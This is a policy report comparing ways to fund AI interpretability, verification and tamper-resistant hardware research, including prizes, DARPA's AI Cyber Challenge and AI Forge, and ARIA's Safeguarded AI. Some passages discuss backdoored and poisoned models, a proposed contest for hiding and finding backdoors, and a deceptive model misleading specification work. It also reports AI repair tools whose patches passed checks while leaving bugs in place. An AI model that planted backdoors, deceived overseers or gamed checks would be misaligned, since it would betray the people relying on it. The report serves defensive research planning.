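DARPA also paid for an earlier attempt to make AI understandable, the Explainable AI programme, which supported 11 research teams from 2017 to 2021. The teams built systems that explained their decisions, for example by highlighting the parts of a photograph that had led to a label, and tested whether the explanations helped people. A team of psychologists studied what makes an explanation useful.

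David Gunning and colleagues reported in their 2021 retrospective that people preferred systems that provided explanations. The explanations improved people's performance only if the task was hard enough for them to need help, and complicated explanations could hinder them. The programme left a public toolkit and a large set of experiments with users.

These results are relevant to the grid operator, who has minutes to decide whether to trust a recommendation. They are much less useful to an auditor, because an explanation can satisfy its user without correctly describing the computation. The programme ended the year before ChatGPT appeared, and its lessons about people have lasted better than its methods for explaining particular kinds of model. This is a reason for the next programme to fund tests and experiments that will remain useful after current models are replaced.

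### Who chooses the work and who can stop it

A DARPA programme manager designs a programme, persuades the agency's leaders to approve it, chooses the teams and can drop those that miss their targets. This gives one well-informed person an unusual amount of control, but managers usually serve for three to five years, and a programme may lose its advocate when its manager leaves. The agency can also test an idea with a concept study of 6 to 12 months before starting a programme.

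In a focused research organization, a funder agrees to a team's goal and the team decides how to reach it. One such organization has maintained and improved the proof assistant Lean since 2023, with philanthropic money and a plan to run for five years. Universities are poorly suited to this work because fixing bugs and answering users' questions rarely lead to publications.

IFP's proposed X-Labs would give whole research institutes long-term block grants of $10 million to $50 million a year, which they could divide as they liked. IFP suggested starting with about 1 per cent of the science agencies' budgets, which it said would not require a new law. One type of grant would support focused research organizations. Another would support basic science institutes, funding a group of people rather than a project. A third would pay scouts to find and fund promising ideas before most experts agreed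 on them. Teams hoping to found an institute could first apply for $1–3 million in seed money.

| Form of funding | Who chooses the work | Who can stop it |
|---|---|---|
| DARPA programme | The programme manager, with the agency's approval | The manager or the agency, usually between phases |
| Focused research organization | The team, within a goal agreed with the funder | The funder, at agreed milestones; otherwise it ends on schedule |
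| X-Labs institute for basic science | The institute's leaders | The institute for a single project; the government mainly by not renewing the grant |

Interpretability probably needs the freedom of a block grant more than the other two fields do. When Google DeepMind's team found that simple probes beat its autoencoders, it could change direction at once. A university group with a five-year grant to build autoencoders would have found that harder. But an institute with a block grant may stay attached to its own method, and without an agreed measure the government will struggle to tell whether it is right to persist. NIH could drop weak sequencing centres because it had such a measure, the cost of each finished base.

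Tamper-resistant hardware is better suited to a DARPA programme with a red team, because the manager can decide whether to continue based on whether the attacks succeed. Verification needs both a DARPA programme and a focused research organization. The programme can show that a verified helicopter resists attack, but somebody has to keep updating the proofs and tools after it ends. A focused research organization can do this for a few years, after which it also has to find a permanent owner for the work.

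## Payment for results

If nobody wins a prize contest, the government keeps its money and the teams that entered lose what they spent. In its March 2025 submission, IFP gave this as a reason to use prizes, arguing that they let an agency set ambitious goals without much financial risk. A prize therefore works only if somebody else is willing to take on that risk.

The three arrangements IFP suggested divide the risk differently. A prize goes to whoever passes a published test or does best on it. An advance market commitment promises a price for a future product. Challenge-based acquisition offers a contract to a supplier whose demonstration works.

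| Arrangement | Who bears the cost of failure | When money moves | What must be specified first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prize | The entrants | After the judges name a winner | The test and the rules for scoring it |
| Advance market commitment | The developer, who may also share the risk of low demand | As buyers take delivery | The product's properties, the price and the amount of money |
| Challenge-based acquisition | The suppliers, until the agency signs a contract | After a successful demonstration | The problem and the demonstration |

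### Why a team might stay out

Suppose the government offers $10 million for the best tamper-resistant server enclosure, and ten equally able teams are thinking of entering. Each has one chance in ten, so each expects to win $1 million on average. If an enclosure costs $5 million to develop, the average entrant loses $4 million. Entering makes financial sense only if

pV/n + B > C

where V is the prize, n is the number of teams, p is the chance that anybody wins, C is the cost of the project, and B is the value of everything else a team gets from taking part. If somebody is certain to win and B is zero, the prize covers the costs of two teams. If there is only an even chance that anybody wins, it covers one.

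B can be large. A company might sell the enclosure afterwards, a university might get publications and good students, and a sponsor might get publicity. If all ten teams enter for such reasons, the government gets $50 million of work for $10 million, although much of it may be duplicated. But a prize for something with no other use attracts few entrants. Cloud companies might want a better enclosure to protect their own models, but few would have their own reasons to develop a location check for export controls.

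A team also has to spend its $5 million before the judges pay anyone, which a large company can do more easily than a university group or a start-up.

Stage payments reduce both problems. Suppose the ten teams first build a small prototype for $250,000 each. The judges choose two finalists and pay each of them $3 million at once, and the better finished enclosure later wins the remaining $4 million. A team's expected winnings are still $1 million, because the government still pays out $10 million. But eight of the teams stop after the prototype, so a team's expected cost falls from $5 million to $1.2 million:

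$0.25 million + (1/5 × $4.75 million) = $1.2 million

A team now needs only another $200,000 of expected benefit to break even, and a finalist already has most of the money for the second stage. In exchange, the government takes on some of the risk. It spends $6 million even if both finalists fail, and the judges may eliminate the team that would have done best.

### Driverless vehicles

DARPA's contests for driverless vehicles moved towards this kind of arrangement. In March 2004 the agency offered $1 million for the fastest vehicle to complete a course of about 142 miles through the Mojave Desert within ten hours. Teams received the route two hours before the start and could not steer their vehicles by remote control. Fifteen vehicles qualified. The one that got furthest, from Carnegie Mellon University, got stuck after a little over seven miles, and DARPA kept the prize money.

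DARPA doubled the prize and tried again in October 2005. This time five of the 23 finalists completed a 132-mile course, four of them within ten hours. Stanford University's car won in just under seven hours, with Carnegie Mellon's two vehicles close behind. Volkswagen had supplied Stanford's car, so the team had support beyond the prize.

The 2007 contest took place in a mock town on a closed air base. Vehicles had to drive about 60 miles in under six hours, obeying traffic laws among other moving cars. The prizes were $2 million, $1 million and $500,000, but DARPA had also offered 11 teams up to $1 million each for development. All three prize winners came from that group. By then, DARPA was willing to spend about three times as much on development as on prizes.

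The contests worked well because the goal was easy to test. Anyone could see whether a vehicle had reached the finish, even though nobody knew beforehand which combination of sensors and software would work. The contests also trained people whom industry later hired. Sebastian Thrun, who led the Stanford team, later started Google's driverless-car project. Turning the winning technology into a public driverless taxi service still took more than a decade.

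### A promise to buy vaccines

Pneumococcal bacteria cause pneumonia and meningitis, and in the 2000s they killed hundreds of thousands of young children a year, mostly in poor countries that could not afford the vaccine. In 2007 five governments and the Gates Foundation promised $1.5 billion to change this. To qualify for the money, a vaccine had to cover the strains that caused at least 60 per cent of serious cases in the region where it would be used, among other requirements.

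A company that joined had to supply the vaccine for ten years at no more than $3.50 a dose. In return, it got a share of the $1.5 billion, paid as an extra $3.50 on each of its early doses. The money was shared out in proportion to how many doses each company promised towards a target of 200 million a year. GSK and Pfizer joined in 2010 with 30 million doses a year each, or 15 per cent of the target, which entitled each of them to $225 million. That covered the extra payment on about 64 million doses, a little over two years' supply. After that, the companies had to continue at the lower price.

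The economists Michael Kremer, Jonathan Levin and Christopher Snyder reported in 2020 that the vaccines had saved an estimated 700,000 lives. Use of the vaccine in poor countries also caught up with the world average about five years sooner than use of the rotavirus vaccine, which had no such commitment. This suggests that the commitment sped up adoption, though the two vaccines differ in other ways.

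However, GSK's and Pfizer's vaccines were already in the last stages of development when the donors made their promise, so the money mainly encouraged the companies to build enough factory capacity. Médecins Sans Frontières, the medical charity, argued that the donors were overpaying two large companies. An Indian manufacturer later offered a qualifying vaccine for $2 a dose.

This is better evidence for using a purchase promise to get a working enclosure into thousands of data centres than for using one to invent it. If the government promised to buy 5,000 enclosures, each at $10,000 above its production cost, it would offer $50 million towards development and factories. The equivalent for interpretability might be a promise to buy a thousand model audits a year, but the buyers would first have to define an acceptable audit.

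### A competition without a cash prize

In 1997 NIST invited cryptographers to design a replacement for the government's ageing encryption standard, and offered no prize money. Entries had to encrypt data in blocks of 128 bits, with keys of 128, 192 or 256 bits, and the winner had to let anyone use the design for free. NIST accepted 15 entries in 1998 and cut them to five the following year.

Nobody could prove that any of the designs was secure, so NIST published them all and asked the world's cryptographers to break them. Entrants had a strong reason to attack one another's work. When Deutsche Telekom presented its entry at the first conference, people in the audience found a serious weakness on the spot. NIST chose a design by two Belgians, Joan Daemen and Vincent Rijmen, over finalists from companies such as IBM. In 2001 it became the Advanced Encryption Standard (AES), which now protects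 much of the internet's traffic.

In the formula, V was zero, but B was very large for anyone who wanted to be the designer of the world's encryption standard, and C was small because a few people could design a cipher without special equipment. Attacks also cost little, since any cryptographer could download an entry and start work. Enclosures offer less fame and cost more to build. An organiser could still copy NIST's rule that designs must be public, so that security doesn't depend on attackers not knowing the design. But it would have to supply sample enclosures and pay people to attack them.

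### The AI Cyber Challenge

From 2023 to 2025 DARPA ran a contest for AI systems that find and repair bugs in open-source software without human help. Zhang, Park and colleagues (2026), in *SoK*, report that 42 teams entered and seven reached the final. DARPA (2024) awarded each of the seven $2 million for reaching the final, a total of $14 million, or about $333,000 per entrant. DARPA's *AI Cyber Challenge marks pivotal inflection point for cyber defense* (2025) announced awards of $4 million, $3 million and $1.5 million for results in the final, a total of $8.5 million. The last-placed team had already earned its $2 million when its system crashed early in the final and did almost nothing afterwards.

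The final ran for about 143 hours. Each team got $85,000 of cloud computing and $50,000 of credit for using language models. The organisers had planted 63 bugs in real programs, including the network tool Wireshark and the file-transfer program curl. A system could earn points for repairing a bug, submitting an input that triggered one, judging somebody else's bug report, or submitting a package that linked these together. Repairs earned three times as many points as triggering inputs. According to Trail of Bits (2025), the company that came second, the rules also rewarded speed and accuracy.

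The systems found 54 of the planted bugs (86 per cent) and repaired 43 (68 per cent), compared with 37 and 25 per cent in the semifinal. They also found bugs that nobody had planted. DARPA counted 18 of these, with 11 repaired, while Zhang and colleagues later counted 25, with 12 repaired. Some of these mattered little to the software's maintainers, according to the Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF). For example, the maintainers of Apache POI, which reads office documents, tell users to expect errors when they open a file, so they didn't regard such errors as security problems.

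DARPA put the average cost at about $152 per task and compared this with bug bounties, which can run to hundreds of thousands of dollars. But DARPA's *AIxCC Main Stage Presentation* counts any successful input, repair, judgement or package as a task. It also gives the total spending on computing and language models as $359,000, which is about $5,000 for each of the 72 different bugs DARPA counted. This is still cheap, but it leaves out the prizes and the teams' two years of work.

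The organisers of DARPA's contest checked whether a repair stopped the known crashes without breaking the program's tests, which is a much weaker standard than proof. Zhang and colleagues found that even the more accurate systems produced wrong repairs 16 to 21 per cent of the time. They also tried two simpler AI repair tools on the same bugs. Among the repairs that passed every automatic check, experts found that 38 per cent of one tool's and 46 per cent of the other's were wrong. Some stopped an endless loop by limiting the number of repetitions, which left the cause in place. Another stopped a crash in an image program but changed the colours at the edges of the picture. A proof that the program never misuses memory would not have caught the wrong colours, because that requires a specification of the correct ones.

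The scores are a poor guide to which team had the best ideas. Team Atlanta won with 393 points to Trail of Bits' 219, and Zhang and colleagues attribute most of the gaps between teams to reliability. Wireshark alone needed about a terabyte of disk space, which probably helped to cripple two strong systems midway through the contest. A penalty for inaccurate submissions cost Theori second place and $1.5 million. Reliability and accuracy are reasonable things to reward in software meant to run unattended, but these results show how much a prize depends on the details of its test.

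### What happened after the prizes

The rules required finalists to release their systems as open-source software. *ATLANTIS* (2025), Team Atlanta's account of its system, says teams would also get help turning their systems into products. DARPA and its partner agency added $1.4 million to put the technology to use. According to The Record's *AI Cyber Challenge winners at DEF CON 2025*, teams could get this money only by showing they had deployed their systems in critical infrastructure projects.

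Adoption was still slow. In March 2026, seven months after the final, *OSS-CRS* (Chin, Kim and colleagues, 2026) found that all seven systems remained "largely unusable" outside their original teams. The teams had built them for large cloud clusters with budgets of hundreds of dollars per program, while a volunteer maintainer may have one computer and no budget. Chin and colleagues developed a common framework for running the systems, which OpenSSF took over in April (Diecks, *From AIxCC to OpenSSF*, 2026). Some teams have also used their systems to find bugs in the Linux kernel and in CUPS, a widely used printing system, according to OpenSSF's *What's in the SOSS?* (2026).

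The contest produced working technology, but the money for deployment was only about 6 per cent of what DARPA paid the finalists. A sponsor that wants people to use the results could hold back more of the prize until independent maintainers have run the winning system for, say, six months.

### The Senate bill on AI prizes

The *AI Grand Challenges Act of 2026* (S.3809), a U.S. Senate bill, would make prizes of this kind a regular programme. It would give the National Science Foundation a year to start awarding prizes for "specific, well-defined, and measurable" challenges in at least one of 16 categories. One category is cybersecurity, and another covers problems with AI itself, including robustness, interpretability and safety. Before each contest, the foundation's director would have to publish the problem, the targets, the measures of success and the method for checking entries.

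Each winner would get at least $1 million. The only compulsory contest is for cancer, and each of its winners would get at least $10 million. The foundation could therefore comply with the law without offering a prize for interpretability. Individual winners would have to be American citizens or permanent residents, and companies would have to be incorporated and mainly based in the United States. This would exclude many possible entrants in a field spread across several countries.

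The bill provides no money. The director could ask other agencies, states, companies and charities to contribute, but could not consider their support when choosing winners. A company has less reason to sponsor a contest that pays outsiders to find faults in its models than one for a product it wants to buy.

Senators Cory Booker (Democrat), Mike Rounds (Republican) and Martin Heinrich (Democrat) introduced the bill on 9 February 2026. FedScoop's *Lawmakers take another shot at NSF-run prizes for using AI* reports that a 2024 version failed to advance in either chamber. In June 2026 the new bill was still in the Senate Commerce Committee, according to PolicySoup's *AI Grand Challenges Act of 2026* (2026). The House version was not among the ten AI bills that the House Science Committee considered that month. If Congress does not pass the bill before its term ends in early January 2027, the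 sponsors will have to reintroduce it.

Another Senate bill, the Future of AI Innovation Act, would also create prize contests, according to MeriTalk's *Bipartisan Senators Revive Bill to Codify Federal AI Standards Center*. These would focus on combining AI with other technologies such as quantum computing.

### Which payment suits which field

A sponsor's main practical concern is the cost of testing success. In formal verification, a proof checker can check a submission almost at once, and entrants can run the same checker before they submit. Entrants also risk little by attempting a proof. In tests by Yang and colleagues, Claude Opus 4.5 attempted a typical proof for about $14 of computing.

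An agency could pay for each proof separately. It could publish a list of statements about a widely used library, offer $100 for a proof of each, and raise the offer every week for those that remain unproved. The agency wouldn't need to know in advance which proofs were hard. Entrants might wait for a higher price, but they would risk losing the payment to someone who submits a proof first.

The agency would still have to pay people in advance to write the specifications, since checking a proof doesn't show whether the specification is right. Before paying for any proofs, the agency could also offer a reward to anyone who finds a wrong program that satisfies a specification.

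Testing an enclosure costs more. If it costs $500,000 to have experts attack one for several months, testing ten entries would cost $5 million, half as much as the prize. Stage payments help as well, because the judges can use heat tests and simple drilling to choose two finalists and save the expensive attacks for them. If the Defense Department means to use the enclosures itself, challenge-based acquisition may be better than a prize, because the winner gets a customer. The contract should also include money for other experts to attack the enclosure later.

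Interpretability has no agreed test of success, so a prize rewards whatever the judges choose to measure. If they score how well an explanation reconstructs a model's activations, entrants will improve their reconstructions, even though the features in them may be wrong. IFP's March submission recommended prizes for fields "where a clear goal can be specified", but proposed them for interpretability without specifying a goal. It also suggested a prize for open-source models with "positive proof that they have no back doors", but nobody yet knows how to provide such proof.

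IFP's June argument supports the opposite view, because a prize spares officials from choosing between methods on which researchers disagree. One of the grand challenges that Jensen and colleagues list gives this some historical support. In 1714 the British Parliament offered a prize for a way to find a ship's longitude. Many experts expected the answer to come from astronomy, and a grant committee would probably not have funded John Harrison, the carpenter and self-taught clockmaker who solved the problem with a watch.

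Parliament specified that to win the full £20,000, a method had to determine longitude to within half a degree after a voyage to the West Indies. Because the Earth turns 15 degrees an hour, a watch could be wrong by no more than two minutes, and Harrison's lost about five seconds on its way to Jamaica. Even so, the prize officials demanded more tests and copies of the watch, and he spent another decade fighting for the rest of his money. Interpretability researchers disagree about the goal as well as the method, and a prize resolves only the disagreement about method.

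IFP's argument therefore works best where a sponsor can define the goal, such as finding planted backdoors. A contest could borrow from the AES competition by having some teams hide backdoors and others look for them. The referees would know each trigger, so they could easily check whether a backdoor worked and whether anybody had found it. They would pay the searchers for correct finds, deduct money for false alarms on clean models, and pay the hiders for working backdoors that nobody found. The undetected backdoors would make good test cases for the next round.

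## What governments have funded since 2025

The White House's AI Action Plan, published in July 2025, supported interpretability more than IFP's other two challenges. It recommended a technology programme on AI interpretability, AI control and adversarial robustness. DARPA was to lead the programme with the National Science Foundation (NSF) and the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a unit of NIST that tests AI models. "Control" here means techniques that make an AI system reliably do what its operators intend, and "adversarial robustness" means a system's ability to keep working under attack.

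Elsewhere in the plan, the White House called for security standards for AI data centres that serve the military and intelligence agencies, and asked officials to explore location checks on advanced chips. These requests cover part of IFP's hardware agenda, but through standards and enforcement rather than research.

### AI Forge and its fifteen challenges

The three agencies called their programme AI Forge. In January 2026 they held a workshop with eight leading AI companies and the chief AI officers of more than fifteen military and intelligence agencies. In June they published 15 research challenges, five on each of the plan's three subjects. DARPA's *AI Forge* report presents these challenges as the participants' consensus.

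DARPA justifies the spending much as Kraprayoon did, by arguing that companies neglect work with no immediate commercial payoff. Marge (2026), the DARPA manager who runs the programme, said in a talk, *Frontier AI for National Security*, "The market will not solve this organically". The argument is convincing for some of the challenges, such as building a sandbox (a restricted environment) that would stop an AI agent from moving data between levels of military secrecy, because few commercial customers need one. It is less convincing for interpretability in general, because Goodfire has found investors and customers for it.

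The interpretability challenges ask, in brief:

1. How can researchers turn experiments on the causes of a model's decisions into tools that let operators predict, explain and audit its behaviour?
2. When a system fails only after a long series of interactions, how can investigators find the cause without seeing inside the model?
3. How can software produce explanations suited to different users and kinds of data, and check that they are true?
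4. How can operators trace an AI agent's goals, plans, use of tools and changes to its memory?
5. How can people judge scientific work by an AI system that knows more than they do?

DARPA is funding work that continues the research on patching and circuit tracing. It also wants to know how the mechanisms inside a model behave under stress and how they change during operation. Circuit tracing still doesn't give satisfying insight for most prompts, so a tool that an operator could rely on is a long way off.

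The second needs only a complete record of what happened, not access to a model's internals. Suppose the grid company's model recommends slightly more load every day for a month until a line fails. An investigator could replay the month with one earlier message removed and see whether the drift stops. Testing 1,000 messages this way takes 1,000 replays. If a combination of two messages caused the drift, there are 499,500 pairs to try, and each replay covers a month of work, so the researchers would need some way of guessing where to look.

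On the third challenge, DARPA warns that automation could produce "fluent but unfaithful narratives" that lead people to trust a model too much. Anthropic's natural language autoencoders already have this problem. The fifth challenge somewhat resembles the problem mathematicians faced in October 2026, when OpenAI released hundreds of manuscripts, some without machine-checked proofs. It has little to do with interpretability in IFP's sense.

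None of the five has a numerical target. DARPA wants researchers to measure their methods with demanding benchmarks based on real missions, but most of those benchmarks do not exist yet, so nobody can say what would count as completing a challenge. Creating them is a sensible thing to fund first in a field that has no agreed test of success.

The control challenges cover models that recognise their own uncertainty and ask for help, records of where each part of a system came from, secure sandboxes, ways to correct agents while they work, and tests that predict how an agent will perform in use. The robustness challenges cover poisoned training data, attackers who probe a system repeatedly, groups of agents in which some have been turned against the rest, models that keep learning after release, and better benchmarks.

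The challenge on poisoned data is the most relevant to the grid company's backdoor. DARPA thinks nobody can guarantee the integrity of internet-scale training data. It therefore wants ways to limit how much a suspect part of the data can influence a model, and tests that detect a backdoor's effects even if nobody finds the doctored examples.

The programme's control challenges overlap somewhat with tamper-resistant hardware and software verification, though neither field is one of its three subjects. DARPA suggests signing an AI system's components cryptographically, so that an operator can tell exactly what is running, and wants sandboxes that are provably secure by design. But a signature won't stop someone who opens the server and reads the weights, and a proof that a sandbox is secure doesn't cover the grid company's old control software.

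### Who can apply and what they get

DARPA's *AI Forge Program* (2026), a request for information sent to universities on 1 June, describes projects worth $750,000 to $3 million or more, lasting up to a year, with several awards a year. The first round, however, capped each project at $1.5 million, including salaries and overheads, according to *About AI Forge*, a page by GovSignals, the company that runs the programme's website. Computing is budgeted separately.

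Each university may submit one five-page proposal per round, on a single challenge. A university with one strong interpretability group and another that studies poisoned data has to choose between them, although its researchers can join another university's bid. Project leaders must be American citizens or permanent residents, and national laboratories can't take part. These rules keep the number of proposals manageable, but they may also prevent the agencies from seeing a university's other good ideas.

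The winners are expected to release their results under a permissive open-source licence. This openness supports the case for public funding, because the laboratories and their contractors have less reason to publish what they learn.

Riverside Research, a non-profit, handles the applications and contracts. A governing council picks some teams to present at a "Pitch Day", then chooses the winners. In Marge's diagram of the programme, the AI companies form a scientific advisory board and provide computing power and credits for their models. In return, they can expect early access to software, contact with potential recruits and help with security clearances. It matters that the council makes the final decision, not the companies, because a company may be reluctant to support a project that could expose faults in its own models.

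The promised access to frontier models is also of limited use. Model credits normally give researchers a model's outputs but not the activations that produced them, and the answers to applicants' questions that GovSignals has published mention credits and cloud computing but not weights or activations. Credits would be enough for the challenge on delayed failures, but a team studying the internal causes of a decision would have to use an open model or persuade a company to give it deeper access. Bau and colleagues complained about the same obstacle in 2025.

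### What followed the June call

Nearly 130 universities replied, according to DARPA's *AI Forge* web page. On 26 August 2026, thirteen months after the Action Plan, GovSignals listed 129 participating institutions, no active projects and no published results. As of 24 October, DARPA's page still listed no awards and no total budget. Marge contrasts the programme's fast six-month cycles with rigid government purchasing that takes years. But in the same talk, Marge notes that new AI models now come out more than once a year, so companies replaced their leading models at least once while the agencies were still setting the programme up.

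Without the total, we can only estimate the programme's spending roughly. If the council chose ten projects in each six-monthly round and each cost $1.5 million, the programme would spend $30 million a year, a fifth of what Goodfire raised in February 2026. Spread evenly over 15 challenges, that would be $4 million per challenge over two years. By comparison, the IAPS survey asked experts what $10 million over two years would achieve in a single area. The programme could still produce useful tools and benchmarks, but it would be far smaller than the Human Genome Project.

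A year is also short for basic research. A team could compare existing methods or build a collection of test models in that time, but starting on a new theory of how models work would be risky. The frequent rounds partly make up for this, because a team that finds its method doesn't work can propose something else six months later.

NSF says the agencies will revisit the challenges every six months, and the challenges have already changed. GovSignals' *Accelerating AI breakthroughs for national security* lists a fourth subject, "AI Assurance". The page is probably more recent than the others, since it calls CAISI by a new name, the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence. Assurance usually means assembling evidence that a system is fit for use, which can include mathematical proofs, so the new subject might include some verification research.

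Interpretability now has two challenges, "Predict Emerging Failure" and "Establish Causal Accountability", instead of five. The agencies want to know whether researchers can detect a failure early enough to act on it, find its cause and correct it. This aim is narrower than understanding a model, and it suits a programme of one-year projects better because researchers can check a forecast of failure against what happens. It also resembles the practical direction Nanda's team took at Google DeepMind.

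The programme's future depends partly on the federal budget. The Cipher Brief reports that the White House's request for fiscal 2027 would cut federal research and development funding and raise defence spending to nearly $1.5 trillion. Unless Congress changes these plans, interpretability research may depend even more on what the military wants from it.

### American money for proofs and protected hardware

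Verified software has no equivalent of AI Forge, but several smaller programmes cover parts of what IFP asked for in March 2025. DARPA funds automatic translation of old code through TRACTOR, and it funded automatic bug repair through the AI Cyber Challenge. Its PROVERS programme, which predates IFP's request, funds work to make proof tools usable by ordinary defence engineers. Another programme, expMath, began in 2025 and supports AI systems that break a mathematical problem into lemmas and translate between ordinary mathematical writing and formal proofs.

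In February 2026 DARPA added CLARA, a program that combines machine learning with automated reasoning, meaning software that draws conclusions by fixed logical rules. According to *AI assurance the aim of new DARPA program* (Daigle, 2026), DARPA thinks adding reasoning software to a finished language model gives only weak assurance, so it wants teams to build the two together. In the grid company's case, a neural network might estimate how hot each line will get, and a set of logical rules would then derive the recommendation. An engineer could check every step of that derivation, but the estimate could still be wrong, and the error would carry through to the recommendation.

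The Defense Department also supports a university project with a similar aim. *UMD Researcher Helps Lay the Mathematical Foundation* (Ventsias, 2026) describes a five-year, $7.5 million award to a team led by Rutgers University, of which the University of Maryland may get up to $1.4 million. The researchers want to combine the statistics of learning with rule-based reasoning, and plan to release open-source software. With five years of funding, they have more freedom to change direction than an AI Forge team, but little of their work bears directly on the old software in power stations.

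For hardware, the government has mainly contributed rules and standards. NIST has drafted its analysis of data-centre security, and the Chip Security Act would require exporters to show that nobody has diverted their chips. Neither funds the development of enclosures that erase their keys when someone drills into them. A requirement to verify chips' locations may increase the need for such research, since the checks are reliable only if the chip's key is well protected.

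### Britain's Safeguarded AI

Safeguarded AI, run by Britain's ARIA, may be the largest public programme devoted to AI-assisted verification. It started in mid-2024 with a budget of £59 million and is due to end in late 2027. Its original aim, which followed the "guaranteed safe AI" plan, was to show that advanced AI could do valuable work in safety-critical industries under mathematical guarantees. ARIA hoped this would build agreement that powerful AI should act only through a "gatekeeper", a system that checks the AI's proposals against a model of the world before anyone carries them out.

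ARIA has since changed the programme's spending and aim. *Safeguarded AI*, the programme's second thesis (Ammann, May 2026), gives two reasons. AI had improved faster than ARIA expected, so ARIA cancelled the part of the programme that would have trained specialised models and moved its £18 million into verification tools. International agreement on gatekeepers had also become less likely, so the programme now concentrates on making software and infrastructure more resilient.

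Moving the money looks like a good decision. Amazon's EasyProver got its results with a general-purpose Claude model and no extra training, which suggests that an ARIA-funded specialised model might have been out of date before it was finished. The tools around the model are more likely to last. But the change leaves the original political problem unsolved, because AI companies could still choose not to use better verification tools.

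The tools start with a common mathematical language for describing systems. An electricity grid involves on-off switches, continuously varying voltages, weather that nobody can predict exactly and perhaps a neural network that controls some of the equipment. Engineers usually describe these in different ways, which makes it hard to prove anything about the whole system.

Another part of the programme would replace the files in which people now store programs and proofs. Ammann describes a database that accepts a new claim only if a valid proof comes with it. Many AI agents could work on their own copies and merge their changes later. Suppose one agent raises a power line's limit from 100 to 110 megawatts while another finishes a proof that assumes 100. An ordinary system for merging text might combine the two changes without flagging a conflict, because the agents edited different parts of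 the text. The database would identify the assumption that no longer holds.

Some systems are too complicated for an ordinary proof, so ARIA also wants the database to store certificates. A certificate is a mathematical object that shows a system has some property, and it is hard to find but much easier to check. The classic example is a Lyapunov function, which measures how far a system is from its intended state. If the measure falls at every step, the system is settling toward that state.

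Suppose the grid's frequency is x hertz away from its target, and a controller overcorrects so that every second the error changes sign and halves. Take x² as the measure:

x_next = −0.5x, so x_next² = 0.25x²

An error of 0.2 hertz becomes −0.1 and then 0.05, while the measure falls from 0.04 to 0.01 and then 0.0025. The equation shows that the measure falls to a quarter of its value every second, whatever the starting error, so nobody has to simulate each case. A neural controller has no such simple equation, but an AI system can train a second network to act as the measure. A checker then tests whether the measure falls across the whole range of possible states. If the checker finds a state where the measure doesn't fall, the system uses that state in the next round of training.

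Ammann expects that as proofs become easier to produce, the remaining risk will be mostly in specifications and assumptions. ARIA is therefore paying for tools that show people the edge cases and hidden assumptions in a specification, so that a small team can supervise a large number of agents. It also funds research on who should decide what a specification requires. On the power grid, for example, a lower risk of blackouts may mean higher bills, and a proof checker can't determine the right balance between them.

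The programme will first apply its tools to cybersecurity. ARIA hopes to move on to energy, transport and medical devices, and is looking for uses that could eventually be worth hundreds of millions of pounds a year. Its examples also include checking that processors match their designs, which would help rule out design errors in a secure chip but wouldn't protect it from physical attacks such as drilling. In May 2026 ARIA had allocated all the money for tools but not all the money for applications, and was considering another call for proposals in 2027.

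One of the programme's open questions is whether the best AI models will remain reasonably steerable until 2030. People don't need to trust whoever wrote a proof if a sound checker has verified it, but they will also rely on AI to suggest specifications and point out gaps in them. A deceptive model could do more damage in those tasks than in writing proofs.

### Other programmes outside the United States

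Britain supports interpretability through a different body, its AI Security Institute, which tests advanced models for the government. In July 2025 the institute launched the Alignment Project with £15 million from public, corporate and charitable backers. The project offers grants of up to £1 million for research on keeping AI systems under human control. Interpretability is one of many eligible topics, so its share depends on which proposals win. Amazon's cloud business also offered computing power, and AI Forge wants a similar arrangement with American companies.

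The National Natural Science Foundation of China has for several years run a research plan on explainable and general-purpose AI methods. The plan gives grants to research groups and covers deep learning theory as well as explanation, so it is closer to ordinary science funding than to a grand challenge with a defined endpoint.

The European Union funds related work through Horizon Europe, its seven-year research programme. One project, the European Lighthouse on Secure and Safe AI, began in 2022 with three "grand challenges", on robustness and safety, privacy, and human oversight. The Chinese plan and the European project both predate IFP's proposals, which is some evidence that governments were interested in these problems without the moonshot label.

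### IFP's proposed verification consortium

In July 2026, more than 1,300 employees of leading AI companies signed a letter asking the American government to support an international effort to develop ways of controlling the pace of AI research done by AI systems. IFP responded in August with 23 recommendations, several of which revive its hardware agenda for a new purpose.

IFP thinks the risks are uncertain but serious enough to prepare for. It proposes that experts set thresholds in advance for dangerous kinds of automated research. If a company crossed one, the government would encourage it to move people and computing power to safety research or to products for the public. Companies and countries would be reluctant to do this if their rivals could carry on in secret. IFP therefore wants better "AI verification", which here means checking what other people's AI chips are doing, not proving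 mathematically that software is correct.

IFP's main proposal in this area is an AI Verification Consortium, under the joint leadership of CAISI and industry. The consortium would have three main tasks:

- set up hardware testbeds that government, companies and non-profits could use;
- launch prize competitions, which CAISI would run with money from philanthropists;
- coordinate the construction of a fully verifiable data centre.

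DARPA and NSF would run their own research programmes, and the intelligence agencies would develop ways to monitor computing abroad without the owner's cooperation.

The testbeds are probably the most useful part. Someone who invents a tamper sensor or a device for monitoring traffic between chips has to try it on real equipment. A single rack of advanced chips costs millions of dollars, so few universities can buy one, and even fewer can buy one to cut open. Shared racks would also let the same experts attack every entry under the same conditions, which a fair prize contest needs.

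The operator of a fully verifiable data centre could presumably prove to outsiders what its chips have been computing. Building even one would test whether the separate methods work together. Network taps, power measurements and repeated samples of the declared work might each succeed in a laboratory but fail in a building with thousands of chips, where parts break and engineers constantly change the software.

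Paying for the prizes with philanthropic money is a change from 2025, when IFP wanted DARPA or the Microelectronics Commons to run the hardware contest. The consortium could start without waiting for Congress to fund a contest, but philanthropists who fund prizes don't usually buy thousands of the winning devices. The winners would still need customers, most likely the government and the large cloud companies.

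The proposal also depends on CAISI agreeing to lead the consortium. IFP wants Congress to raise CAISI's total budget to at least $84 million a year. Rival companies would have to share equipment and expertise, as SEMATECH's members did when they worked on machines they all needed to buy. Sharing is harder for monitoring devices, because a company may see them as an expense that helps others check on it.

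IFP also recommends that the United States use its AI talks with China to prepare verification measures. If the devices are meant for an agreement between the two countries, Chinese experts will have to inspect them too. This is a reason to publish the designs, and it makes a contest restricted to American entrants less useful.

IFP's list still includes theft of model weights, but as a separate recommendation. Defence and intelligence agencies would agree on guidelines for protecting the weights and test them in a government facility, much like the pilot data centre that IFP proposed in March 2025. Formal verification of software appears in none of the 23 headings.

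### The money compared

The table sets IFP's latest proposal beside the main programmes. "Unknown" means that no figure or date is available.

| Programme | Field | Form of funding | Sum | Duration |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Forge (US) | Interpretability, control, robustness and, more recently, assurance | University projects chosen after a pitch | Up to $1.5 million each in the first round; total unknown | 12 months per project; programme length unknown |
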